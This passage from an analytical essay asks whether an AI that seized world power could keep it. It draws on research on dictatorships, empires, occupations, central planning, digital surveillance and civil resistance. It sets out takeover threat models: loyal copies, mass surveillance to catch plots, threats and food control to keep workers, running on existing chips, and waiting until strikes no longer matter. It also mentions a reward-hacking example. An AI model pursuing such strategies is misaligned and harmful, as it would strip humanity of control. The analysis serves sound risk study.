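Caplan sees a further obstacle to lasting totalitarian rule. A totalitarian state that shares the world with freer countries has to expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously behind. This is why he considers movement toward world government the great political danger. An AI with no rivals wouldn't face that choice, and if it never handed over power, it would have no heirs to protect from foreign ideas. It would still have to pass on its goals whenever it redesigned itself.

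### Removing several causes at once

We can use Svolik's figures to estimate roughly how much immunity might help a ruler. Suppose an ageless ruler starts with a 10% yearly risk of losing power, divided among the causes in the same proportions as for the dictators Svolik studied.

| Causes removed | Yearly risk that remains | Average length of rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10 years |
| Coups | 3.2% | 31 years |
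| Coups, uprisings and pressure to democratize | 1.2% | 84 years |
| Every cause except foreign intervention | 0.5% | 189 years |

Even in the last row, the risk is more than 7,000 times too high for the ruler to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years. The argument for near-permanence holds only if the risk from every cause almost vanishes, including any cause that no human dictator ever faced.

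The table also assumes that removing one cause leaves the others unchanged, and the record can't support that assumption. Every dictator in these datasets relied on human enforcers and coexisted with other states, and the risks they faced affected one another. Removing human soldiers would make both coups and uprisings less dangerous. The effect on foreign wars is harder to predict. Geddes and colleagues cite several studies finding that dictators who fear punishment after losing office are more likely to start wars, so a secure ruler might start fewer. But a secure ruler would also have nobody around it who could stop it from starting a reckless one.

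Slow dangers are even harder to see in this record, because something else always ended a dictator's rule first. For example, the record could not reveal whether an AI's values would drift over three centuries, or whether its machines shared a fault that appeared once in a thousand years.

The datasets are also far too small to measure yearly risks of collapse low enough to matter for permanence. Geddes and colleagues have 4,587 observations, each covering one country in one year. Even if no regime had fallen in any of them, the data would rule out only yearly risks above about 1 in 1,500, at 95% confidence. They couldn't distinguish a regime likely to last a few thousand years from one likely to last a million.

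## How long conquests and empires last

Empires offer a longer record than modern dictatorships, since a few lasted more than a thousand years. They also resemble an AI takeover more closely in one respect, because most of their subjects never agreed to be ruled. Lists of empires show when each state began and ended, but not whether the conquered people ever regained control. In Australia, for example, British rule ended but the conquered people did not regain control.

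### Lifespans of empires

Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, using dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled. They lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, which is what a constant risk of ending of about 0.45% a year would produce. If the risk was constant, a 200-year-old empire was as likely to end in the next year as a new one.

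Two more flexible distributions, the gamma and the log-normal, fitted slightly better than the exponential. Arbesman preferred the exponential because it has only one adjustable number and no tested theory justified anything more complicated. But a gamma distribution can describe a risk of collapse that rises with an empire's age and then levels off, so his data on 41 empires don't rule out that pattern.

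In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires and again found that lifespans were roughly exponentially distributed, with a mean of 298 years and a median of 210. If the risk of ending were constant, about six of the 168 would be expected to last over a thousand years, and at least five did. A statistical test found no significant departure from the exponential. Ciliberti warns that this doesn't prove the risk was constant, and the standard version of the test is less likely to detect a departure when the mean is estimated from the same data. His explanation is that an empire's neighbours keep adapting too, so centuries of experience give it no lasting advantage.

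*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) found instead that the risk of a premodern state ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. Luke Kemp, who worked on the study, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern appeared in two databases, of 324 and 291 states. It also remained when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. The researchers suggest environmental damage, growing inequality and conflict within the elite as possible causes, but haven't established which of these mattered.

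Fragile states collapse early, just as weak dictators lose power early, and this alone should lower the average risk of collapse among the survivors. If the risk rose anyway, individual states probably became more likely to collapse as they got older. The apparent rise could also come from incomplete records. A kingdom that collapsed after five years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, and if enough such kingdoms are missing, young states will look safer than they were.

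### What the two patterns predict

Constant and rising risks lead to different forecasts even when the average lifespan is the same. The table compares a constant risk of 0.45% a year with one that rises steadily from 0.2% to 0.6% over two centuries and then stays there. The rising-risk figures are illustrative, chosen so that both kinds of state last about 220 years on average.

| Forecast | Constant risk | Rising risk |
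| --- | --- | --- |
| A new state lasts 100 years | 63% | 74% |
| A 300-year-old state lasts another 100 years | 63% | 55% |
| A new state lasts 1,000 years | 1% | 0.4% |
| A new state lasts a million years | effectively zero | effectively zero |

If AI regimes aged as these states seem to have done, their first century would be their safest, and surviving it would be weak evidence that they would survive the next. Outward strength might also be weak evidence of survival. Ciliberti roughly measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered, and found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically ended at about their greatest extent, while longer-lived ones shrank over the last fifth of their lives.

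MacAskill's escape velocity argument instead requires a regime's risk of ending to fall as it ages. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, describes a general version of this idea, in which the longer something has survived, the longer it is likely to continue. None of these studies of empires found that risk falls with age. That doesn't refute MacAskill, because no empire could spend its first decades eliminating every possible rival, but it means his argument has to rest on what is new about AI.

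### What counts as the end of a state

All these results depend on judgments about when each state began and ended. The fall of the eastern Roman Empire, for example, can be dated to 1204, when crusaders sacked Constantinople and divided up the empire's territory, or to 1453, when the Ottomans took the city. Ciliberti's data treat Rome and Byzantium as one empire but count every Chinese dynasty separately. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes the larger of the two databases behind the ageing result. That database counts as endings both a coup that changed China's dynasty and Rome's change from a republic to an empire.

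Whether a dataset merges or splits successive dynasties can change both a state's estimated risk of ending and how that risk appears to change with age. By one count, China had 22 dynasties between 221 BCE and 1912, so it could appear as 22 states or as one that lasted 2,132 years. Merging them lowers the estimated risk and hides any ageing within each dynasty. Splitting them raises the estimate and makes ageing visible, because Chinese dynasties of the past two millennia had an upper limit of around 300 years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

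Scheffer's team used both high and low estimates for disputed dates. This accounts for uncertainty about when a state fell, but not about whether a new dynasty makes a new state. Their check without dynasties partly addresses the second problem. Kemp left out 30 polities because their statehood was doubtful or their dates were too uncertain. Two of them, Elam in ancient Iran and the Venetian Empire, are among the five longest-lived in Ciliberti's list. Few states last that long, so leaving out even a couple can noticeably change the estimated risk that a very old state will end.

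Disputes over how to date empires matter a lot for forecasts of a few centuries, but hardly at all for permanence. Even if better dating showed that the average empire lasted ten times as long as current estimates suggest, an empire facing a constant risk of collapse would still have no realistic chance of lasting a million years.

### Holding conquered land

Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that conquered territory can be worth holding, even when it is a modern industrial society with strong national feeling. A ruthless conqueror can make resistance very dangerous and control people's food and wages, and most of them will then go on working. Nazi Germany, for example, extracted a great deal from occupied Western Europe.

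Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, seems to disagree. He examined 24 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and concluded that occupations fail more often than they succeed. An occupier usually needs a long time to make a territory stable, but a long stay provokes nationalist resistance, and the occupier's own public gets tired of paying for it. Three conditions help:

- The occupied people think they need the occupation, for instance to rebuild after a war.
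- Both sides fear the same outside enemy, as Americans, West Germans and Japanese feared the Soviet Union.
- The occupier makes a believable promise to leave.

Edelstein and Liberman disagree less than it seems, because Edelstein studied only occupiers who intended to leave. He excluded colonies, annexations, Germany's wartime rule over France and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He also judged success partly by cost, and by whether the territory stayed peaceful and friendly after the troops left. An AI that meant to stay would be more like Liberman's conquerors. It would have no impatient voters and wouldn't need people to like it later. But it couldn't make a believable promise to leave, so it might face more resentment than most of the occupiers Edelstein studied.

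An AI might instead rule through human governments it had installed. Downes and Monten (2013), in *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, looked at every twentieth-century case in which a foreign power imposed a new regime. On average, the countries became little more democratic than similar countries that had been left alone. Some of the reasons might matter even to an AI with no interest in democracy. One is that leaders installed by foreign powers often have little support at home. Carlos Castillo Armas, for example, took power in Guatemala in 1954 with American backing and later lost it violently.

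Obedience is a better measure of what an AI would want, and imposed regimes also have a poor record of it. Downes and O'Rourke found in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that imposing a regime on another country damages relations between the two more often than it improves them. A president who served an AI would have a similar problem, because obeying the AI could provoke a revolt, and the president might have to defy it to satisfy the public. The AI could avoid this by governing through its own agents, if it had enough loyal ones.

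### The Mongols and their heirs

Wars among Genghis Khan's descendants, rather than a foreign power, broke up his empire. He died in 1227, and his family held the empire together until his grandson Möngke died in 1259. Two of Möngke's brothers, Kublai and Ariq Böke, then fought a civil war over the succession, and other branches of the family went to war in the Caucasus. The empire split into four Mongol states, in China, Central Asia, Persia and the western steppe. Taagepera gives the Mongol and British empires as examples of states that covered huge areas only briefly.

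The heirs had a common ancestor, similar armies and similar ideas about how to rule, but each wanted the throne for himself. Copies of an AI could divide in the same way if each copy's goals centered on itself.

After the division, the people the Mongols had conquered were still under Mongol rule, but with a different ruler. The Chinese regained control in 1368, when rebels drove out Kublai's descendants and founded the Ming dynasty. Moscow stopped paying tribute around 1480, more than two centuries after the united empire ended. Both recoveries were possible because the conquered peoples still vastly outnumbered the Mongols among them and had kept or rebuilt their own armies and leaders.

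### Mexico and its local allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other cities that wanted to be rid of the Aztecs. Smallpox brought by the Europeans had already killed many of the defenders. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century.

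Tlaxcala received privileges for its help, including considerable local self-government, but it became part of the Spanish empire. Over the following century, disease and forced labour killed a large majority of the indigenous population of central Mexico, and Spain depended much less on its original allies. The alliance had been indispensable for about two years, and an AI's human allies could lose their value just as quickly.

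Spanish rule in Mexico ended in 1821 after 300 years, almost exactly the average in Ciliberti's list. The states that Spain had conquered did not return, and people of Spanish descent led the new country. Indigenous people and their descendants still made up most of the population, and in 1858 Benito Juárez, a Zapotec, became president. So the descendants of the conquered regained a share of power, but in a country whose language of government, religion and borders came largely from the conquest.

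### Australia and permanent loss

Britain founded its first Australian colony at Sydney in 1788. The settlers mostly wanted land rather than subjects, and convicts and free migrants supplied most of the labour. Disease, killings and the loss of land greatly reduced the Aboriginal population, and migration made the settlers a large majority.

The state that conquered Australia has since changed radically in its government and values. Naval and military governors ran the first colony as a prison. Most of the colonies became self-governing in the 1850s, the colonies federated in 1901, and in 1986 the British Parliament gave up its last power to make laws for Australia. The country also abandoned its policy of keeping out non-white immigrants, and in 1992 its High Court rejected the doctrine that the land had belonged to nobody before the British came.

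Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people gained legal rights and recovered some land through these changes, but they didn't regain control of the continent. They now make up about 4% of the population, so they can change national policy only if many other Australians agree. In 2023, for example, voters rejected a proposal to create a body to advise Parliament on their behalf.

A list of empires would record that British rule in Australia ended, though power passed to the settlers' descendants. India was different because the British there were always a tiny minority who relied on Indian soldiers and officials, and when the British left in 1947, Indians took over. In the simple model of one ruler replacing another, the chance that the conquered people take over, *q*, was high in India and close to zero in Australia, and the length of British rule doesn't explain the difference.

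An AI that ruled billions of people and needed their work would resemble the British in India, while one that filled the land with its own machines would resemble the settlers in Australia. In the second case, humans might not regain control even if the AI's values changed completely. Later AI systems might regret the takeover, grant people rights and return some territory, but keep control of the rest.

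The colonization of Australia could be too gloomy a comparison for an AI takeover. Returning the continent would have required millions of settlers to give up power over their own homes, whereas an AI with the resources of the solar system could give back the Earth and lose little. The comparison could also be too hopeful, because Indigenous Australians can vote, hold office and marry other Australians, while humans under AI rule might have no comparable way of gaining influence.

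### Limits that an AI might escape

No empire has ever ruled the whole world, so none of these cases shows how long a world-scale ruler would last. But states have been getting larger. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) estimates that the effective number of political entities, measured by area, fell from nearly a million to 24 over five thousand years. If the trend continued, there would be a single world state around the year 4000.

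If Ciliberti is right that competition with neighbours kept the risk constant, the risk should fall for a world-scale AI, which would have no neighbours. But in the simulation of Old World farming states in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, bigger states didn't last correspondingly longer, even though they had fewer neighbours able to invade them. Internal crises ended about 30% of all the simulated states and all of the largest empires.

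That result partly follows from the model's assumptions. In every simulated state, the elite grows until there aren't enough positions for its members, and then the state breaks down. An AI that decided how many copies of itself to run could avoid this problem. Ciliberti suspects that large empires usually fell to rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis, but he infers this from the shape of his curves rather than from the history of each collapse. Neither study settles what would threaten an empire with no outside enemies.

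Robin Hanson asks in *Will World Government Rot?* whether the absence of competitors could itself be dangerous. Industries with very few firms innovate less, and legal systems become more tangled and harder to change. Programmers can tidy large software systems for a while, but they nearly always eventually discard them and write new ones. An AI could replace its own institutions in the same way, though it would then face the successor problem. Decay would also be less dangerous if nobody were strong enough to exploit it.

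Slow communication made it hard for empires to control their own agents. Cortés defied the governor of Cuba by setting out for Mexico, and Tenochtitlan fell before the king settled their dispute. The fleet that founded Sydney took eight months to get there. A signal can now cross the Earth in about a tenth of a second, so an AI could question and correct an agent anywhere almost immediately. It could also build agents instead of recruiting local ones, although it might depend on human collaborators at first.

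Distance would become a problem again if the AI spread to other stars. A message to the nearest one takes more than four years, and an exchange with the far side of the galaxy would take well over 100,000 years. Colonies would have to make their own decisions for long periods, and any whose goals drifted could become the outside rival that the AI no longer had on Earth. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of many independent groups that leave in different directions and might never be able to coordinate again.

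An AI empire spread over many stars might break up as the Mongol empire did. If its colonies were founded on empty worlds, they wouldn't need local collaborators, and their populations might be entirely AI systems. In that case the breakup would replace one AI ruler with many, and the colonies would have no conquered people to take power back.

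## Whether one ruler can administer a whole civilization

Ancient empires sometimes covered huge areas, but Robin Hanson notes in *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* that they mostly left their subjects' affairs alone as long as the tribute arrived. An AI that ruled the world might try to control much more, even deciding what every factory makes. Economists have argued for a century about whether any central ruler could do that well. Their dispute matters for permanence only if a ruler that governed badly would lose power.

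### What a central planner doesn't know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) distinguished two problems that planners tend to confuse. The first is finding the best use of resources when somebody already knows every resource, technique and preference. This is a problem of logic, and economists can state the conditions for its solution exactly. The second is that nobody has all this knowledge, which is spread among millions of people in fragments that often contradict each other.

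Many of these fragments concern a particular place and moment. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle this week. Hayek argued that statistics can't convey such facts to a central office, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location or quality. A national total for coal doesn't show that half of it is on the wrong side of a broken bridge. *Tacit knowledge*, an idea the philosopher Michael Polanyi developed later, is even harder to report. It consists of skills people can't fully explain, like a welder's feel for a weak joint.

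Prices let people coordinate without pooling what they know. If a tin mine closes, tin gets more expensive and people use less of it, though few of them know why. A planner would have to learn of the closure, work out who could most easily do without tin, and tell them all to use less.

### Whether computers could supply it

In the 1960s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a computer could now solve the planners' equations in less than a second. But that answers only the problem of logic, which Hayek had already set aside, and even this problem gets much harder as the number of variables grows. The statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in 2012 that the work of optimizing a plan grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5. A computer that could optimize a plan with 12 million variables in one second would need about a thousand years for one with 12 billion.

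An AI could avoid most of that work by settling for a good plan instead of the best one. Hayek observed that even a single mind with all the data wouldn't rework the whole plan after every small change. It would give each scarce resource a numerical value and adjust quantities by comparing these values. An AI could likewise run its economy on internal prices, without private owners.

Obtaining the data is harder, though surveillance could supply some of it. For example, sensors can detect an idle machine without a report from the foreman. An AI could also station copies of itself where the information is, instead of sending it all to the centre. Hayek concluded that a planner has to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", and give him enough information to fit his decisions in with everyone else's plans. A human dictator who delegates like this gives power to people who might use it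 against him. An AI with a loyal copy in every factory could delegate without that risk, so its difficulty would largely be keeping the copies loyal rather than gathering information.

An AI that wanted only more computers would be a worse ruler than one that cared about human welfare, but it would have an easier planning problem because it wouldn't need to know how much each person valued one thing over another. Those preferences are harder to observe than the activity of machines.

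A ruler that halted technological progress to protect its values would also find planning easier. Hayek held that economic problems arise only when something changes, so the ruler would have fewer new decisions to make.

### How targets and fear corrupted Soviet data

Better computers would not have corrected the false data that Soviet planners received. Planners set many targets in physical units, and factories met them in the easiest way. Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured output by weight. A manager who beat a target could expect a higher one the next year, so managers hid spare capacity and asked for more materials than they needed.

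Fear also made official information less reliable. The census of 1937 counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than Joseph Stalin had claimed, partly because of the famine a few years earlier. The government suppressed the results, arrested the organizers and shot some of them. Two years later, a new census produced a more acceptable total. Other officials lied for money. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Uzbekistan reported millions of tonnes of cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it.

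An AI's loyal agents would have no careers to protect, so they wouldn't have these reasons to lie. But targets could still distort their work, because an AI trained to raise a measured quantity can come to value the measure itself, much as the AI in the chest-opening experiment kept collecting keys it didn't need. A ruler that judged its copies by their recorded output might get statistics as misleading as the Soviet Union's, even if every copy was sincere. The humans under its rule would still have all the same reasons to lie.

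### The dictator's information problem

Repression makes people hide what they think, so a ruler that relies on it finds it harder to tell who its opponents are. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) describes this as historically a critical weakness of authoritarian government.

Suppose 10% of the population opposes the regime, and 80% of these opponents hide it. A survey will show 2% opposed. If opposition rises to 40%, but fear also rises so that 95% of opponents hide their views, the survey will still show 2%. Ceaușescu's own government called the rally that turned against him, presumably because its information about public opinion was similarly poor.

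Regimes can partly overcome their lack of information. Frantz and colleagues report that the Chinese government often leaves online complaints about local corruption uncensored, which helps it monitor its own officials. Digital surveillance also requires far fewer informers. East Germany's secret police had about one spy for every 66 citizens, and at that ratio a ruler of eight billion people would need about 120 million spies. An AI that read everyone's messages would learn things no survey could reveal, although people who knew it was reading them would write more carefully.

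More data can also make a ruler more confident in its mistakes. *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI may reinforce an autocrat's errors because autocracies lack the open criticism that might correct them. Suppose two cities have equal numbers of dissidents, but the ruler believes that one has twice as many and gives it twice as many cameras. The police may then catch about twice as many dissidents there. A system trained on those arrests will reinforce the ruler's belief and recommend leaving the cameras where they are.

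A ruler could break this loop by placing some cameras at random and comparing what they record. That would catch only the errors it thinks to check for, and copies of one AI may all overlook the same ones.

### What digital control has done for existing regimes

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. After unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province), the local police tended to buy more facial-recognition technology in the next quarter.

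The places with the most surveillance technology often have the most unrest, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used weather conditions that make unrest more likely, which neither the police nor the protesters choose. These conditions led to less unrest in prefectures where the police already had more facial recognition than in other prefectures. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. An equivalent increase in a combined measure of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half, but cameras alone didn't reduce it.

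Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference to unrest. This counts against the idea that the prefectures with less unrest simply had more modern governments. But the police didn't buy their technology at random, so another difference between prefectures might still explain part of the result. The study also measured only unrest, not whether the regime would have fallen without the technology. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

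Frantz and colleagues studied dictatorships from 2001 to 2017, including whether they fell. They measured digital repression with an index based on experts' ratings of six practices, including monitoring social media and shutting down the internet. The chance of a protest in a given year was 58%, and a one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered it by about 4 to 6 percentage points. Torture and political killing also tended to increase when digital repression did, so regimes seem to have used digital tools to direct violence rather than to replace it.

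The evidence that digital repression helps regimes survive is weaker. When Frantz and colleagues compared different regimes, one more unit of digital repression was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.7%. If that effect were real and lasting, it would extend the average regime's life from 27 years to about 42. But the estimate wasn't statistically significant under two other standard methods, and when a regime increased its own digital repression, its risk of collapse hardly changed.

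With only 41 collapses in the data, a moderate effect would have been easy to miss. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2025) has measurements from 2005 to 2024, which could allow a new test with more recent technology. But those data, like the records of how dictators fall, would still cover only rulers with human enforcers.

### Whether large organizations decay

A ruler with good information might still have an organization too inefficient to use it. In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, Hanson relays four explanations for why big firms become inefficient: employees don't see the purpose of their work, senior managers are less accountable, firms can't offer strong enough rewards, and information gets distorted as it passes between layers of management. If each supervisor oversees ten people, an organization covering eight billion needs about ten layers. A report that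 kept 95% of its accuracy at each layer would reach the top with about 60% of its original accuracy.

Hanson is puzzled that big firms don't avoid these losses by running their divisions like separate companies. He suspects that chief executives could do this but won't, because a boss who leaves the divisions alone has less to do and a weaker claim to high pay. An AI might not have this motive to interfere. Its copies could also pass on complete records instead of summaries, though something would still have to decide which of the billions of records deserved attention.

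*Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson's essay on the dangers of having no competitors, also describes how decay sets in. Programmers patch software to suit new uses, and the patches make once-independent parts depend on each other, until any further change becomes difficult. Hanson asks whether a world government would resemble such software or a biosphere, which keeps growing even though the organisms in it decay and die. He also asks whether very simple, modular institutions might prevent the decay.

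His own evidence about firms suggests that decay needn't be fatal. Older firms grow more slowly, but their chance of dying doesn't seem to rise with age. Without competitors, an AI regime that decayed in the same way might stay mediocre for a very long time instead of collapsing.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson later described a danger he had overlooked. He writes that existing forms of government don't seem capable of managing a whole world, and that a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. But *futarchy*, which he invented, might do much better. Voters would choose measurable goals, and betting markets would pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If such a government aimed to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy, Hanson fears it could be very good at preventing rivals from emerging, even as its culture drifted comfortably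 toward extinction.

Betting markets gather scattered knowledge through prices, so futarchy partly answers Hayek's objection to central rule. An AI could use the same method if it let people profit from correct predictions. It would learn less from a market of its own copies, which would have little reason to trade if they all knew the same things and reasoned the same way.

### China as evidence

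*AGI and Lock-in* notes that China already administers close to a fifth of humanity and argues that there seems to be no fundamental barrier to extending that to a world government. This is persuasive as far as size is concerned. With ten people under each supervisor, going from 1.4 billion people to eight billion adds less than one layer of management.

But the Chinese state doesn't decide what every factory makes. It leaves most prices to the market and most public spending to local governments, and it can learn from inventions and mistakes in the rest of the world. It tried much closer control in the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958. Local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. China is good evidence that one government can keep control of a huge population,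 but not that it can direct everything those people do.

### How much governing an AI would need to do

The Communist Party stayed in power throughout that famine. Starving villagers lacked the weapons and organization to overthrow it, and no foreign army invaded. The Soviet Union's economic failures in the 1980s were far milder, yet the regime fell. This may be partly because Soviet officials could compare their country with others. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's argument that party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. If an AI ruled the whole world, there would be no better-run country to compare it with, and the AI's agents might not care if there were one.

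Bad government threatens a ruler mainly when someone can exploit it, and preventing such exploitation takes much less knowledge than directing an economy well. The ruler needs to notice anyone who is assembling an army or building a rival AI, but it doesn't need to know how many screws a town will use next month. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a serious attempt to destabilize the regime would probably take a long series of actions, many of them plainly dangerous.

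If each step in a plot has a 20% chance of giving it away, independently of the others, a ten-step plot would stay secret about 11% of the time and a 64-step plot less than once in a million. A police force that overlooked four-fifths of suspicious acts could therefore still catch nearly every long plot, though a planner that overlooked as much of what was happening would run a disastrous economy. The calculation fails if a single flaw hides every step, as a hack of the whole surveillance system would.

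An AI would have to competently run at least the part of the economy that supplied its chips, electricity and weapons. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a regime could rely on several redundant services that were unlikely to fail at the same time, even if not all of them had perfectly loyal agents. That would still be a big job, especially for chips, and at first the AI might also need human workers. The decay that Hanson describes would be most dangerous in these industries, because a ruler that neglected its power stations for long enough could fall without anyone overthrowing it, while it could survive a badly run shoe industry indefinitely.

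## Human resistance and dependence on human labour

People still run the power stations, chip factories and transport that any AI would depend on, so they might be able to bring down an AI ruler by refusing to work for it, even if they could not defeat it in battle. Such refusals have helped remove many human rulers, but they would matter less as machines took over the work.

### Why rulers need cooperation

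In his classic *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the political theorist Gene Sharp argued that rulers' power comes entirely from other people, who accept their authority, carry out their orders, supply skills, goods and taxes, and punish anyone who disobeys. People do these things out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, and they can stop. If enough of them stop for long enough, the ruler can no longer govern. Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, including strikes and boycotts, with historical examples of each.

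Even punishment depends on obedience, because a dictator needs police to arrest strikers and soldiers to fire on crowds. Ceaușescu lost power once his army stopped using force for him.

A ruler can depend on helpers who are not the people he rules. The settlers in Australia needed little from Aboriginal people, and an AI with enough machines of its own might need nothing from its human subjects.

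### How often resistance has worked

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to change a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. Major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Chenoweth had at first considered proving that violence works better, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019).

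A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, the odds of full success rather than failure were more than six times as high for nonviolent campaigns as for violent ones.

Stephan and Chenoweth admit that their list probably leaves out nonviolent movements that governments crushed at the start. Of the nonviolent campaigns they recorded, 53% succeeded. That rate would fall to 26% if the list were missing about 104 failures for every 100 recorded campaigns, which seems unlikely but not impossible. The list of violent campaigns has a similar gap, since most of it comes from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which excludes armed groups that governments defeated early.

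The labels are a more serious problem, because each campaign in the data is either violent or nonviolent, while many movements mix methods, as the African National Congress did in South Africa. Stephan and Chenoweth classed a campaign as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence, so the campaigns they called nonviolent could still have included riots. In a 2018 study of 103 nondemocratic countries, Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley reported that riots were associated with political liberalization. Movements may also choose nonviolence where the regime already looks ready to give way.

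Levine's notes on Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, record that nonviolence's advantage over violence was growing. But both methods have since become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and about 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. In the 1990s, 65% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded. Chenoweth's explanations include smaller movements, too much reliance on street demonstrations rather than strikes, and governments that have learned how to respond.

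### When soldiers and officials change sides

Stephan and Chenoweth argue that violence against peaceful protesters often backfires. It angers the public and makes soldiers and officials reluctant to obey. Soldiers and officials also have less to fear from joining a peaceful movement than a violent one. When a regime used violence, large-scale defections by its security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's odds of success.

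Some of that association may reflect reverse causation, because soldiers have good reason to desert a regime that is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to cause more military defections than violent ones, but found no significant effect. Among successful campaigns, the security forces defected in about 52% of the nonviolent cases and 32% of the violent ones. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns therefore won without a large military defection. The researchers suggest that civil servants or other civilians may have changed sides instead, as in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe.

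An AI would therefore have to replace officials and workers as well as soldiers to be safe from this kind of resistance. If it did, large crowds could still protest, but no one with power over the regime would be left to change sides.

Sympathy might count for less even before then. Stephan and Chenoweth note that resistance may have less leverage when the two sides differ in culture, religion or language, and an AI could differ from its subjects more than any foreign army does. If an AI ruled the whole world, resisters would also have no help from abroad. Open support from a foreign state more than tripled a campaign's odds of success against a violent regime, whereas international sanctions made no difference.

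### What an AI would still need people for

Every present AI system depends on people for its electricity, repairs and replacement parts. Without people, most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks, as fuel deliveries stopped and faults went unrepaired. Hardly any robots could do this work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories worldwide in 2024, or roughly one for every 800 people in the global workforce. Most repeat a few movements in a space people have prepared for them, and couldn't find and replace a leaking pump in an unfamiliar building.

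More versatile robots would reduce an AI's dependence on human labour, and people are likely to build them because they would be profitable. RAND, an American research organization, warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The AI could then use the robots for repairs, but it would still need someone to make their chips.

Chips are probably the hardest thing for an AI to supply for itself. The Dutch company ASML sells all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine contains more than 100,000 parts, and ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. A war that cut off Taiwan or the Netherlands could stop production even if it damaged no factories.

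An AI could run on existing chips for years. If 10% failed each year, half would still work after nearly seven years. If 5% failed each year, it would take more than thirteen years to lose half. The AI could take replacements from homes and abandoned data centres, and power them with solar panels, which can last about thirty years. It might also build a simpler chip industry than today's, which companies have designed to keep costs down. For example, electron-beam machines can draw very fine patterns on chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines. They are far too slow for a company that has to make a profit, but an AI with no competitors could make up for this by using a great many of them.

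How much people could achieve by refusing to work therefore depends on when the takeover happens.

| What the AI can do without people | What a complete strike would do |
| --- | --- |
| Very little | Cut off its power within days or weeks |
| Run and repair existing machines, but not make chips | Reduce its computing power over years or decades |
| Make everything it needs, including chips and robots | Nothing |

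Whether an AI still needs human labour depends more on the last necessary skill it lacks than on the average level of automation. An AI that had automated 99% of the necessary jobs could still lose its power supply if only people could repair the electrical transformers.

A patient AI would have good reason to wait until it reached the last row, since people are already trying to automate these jobs. A rival AI or the threat of retraction could force it to act sooner. An early takeover would be much easier to reverse, unless the AI could keep people working.

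### Strikes, sabotage, payment and threats

A strike against an AI could fail even if most workers joined it. Suppose the AI needs 50 engineers to keep a region's power on, and 1,000 people there can do the job. More than 95% of them would have to refuse, and each would know that refusing alone would achieve nothing. The AI could offer food, medicine or safety to those who returned. It could also guide an untrained person through a repair step by step, which would make the skilled workers easier to replace.

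Threats might work even better. The ruthless conquerors Liberman describes kept most people working by controlling their wages and food. Strikers also need to eat, and they may run out of supplies before the ruler does. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the Allied advance. The Germans brought in their own staff to run military trains and temporarily blocked food shipments to the western Netherlands. The famine that winter, which the blockade only partly caused, killed roughly 20,000 people. The strike continued until liberation, but Allied armies, not the strike, ended the occupation.

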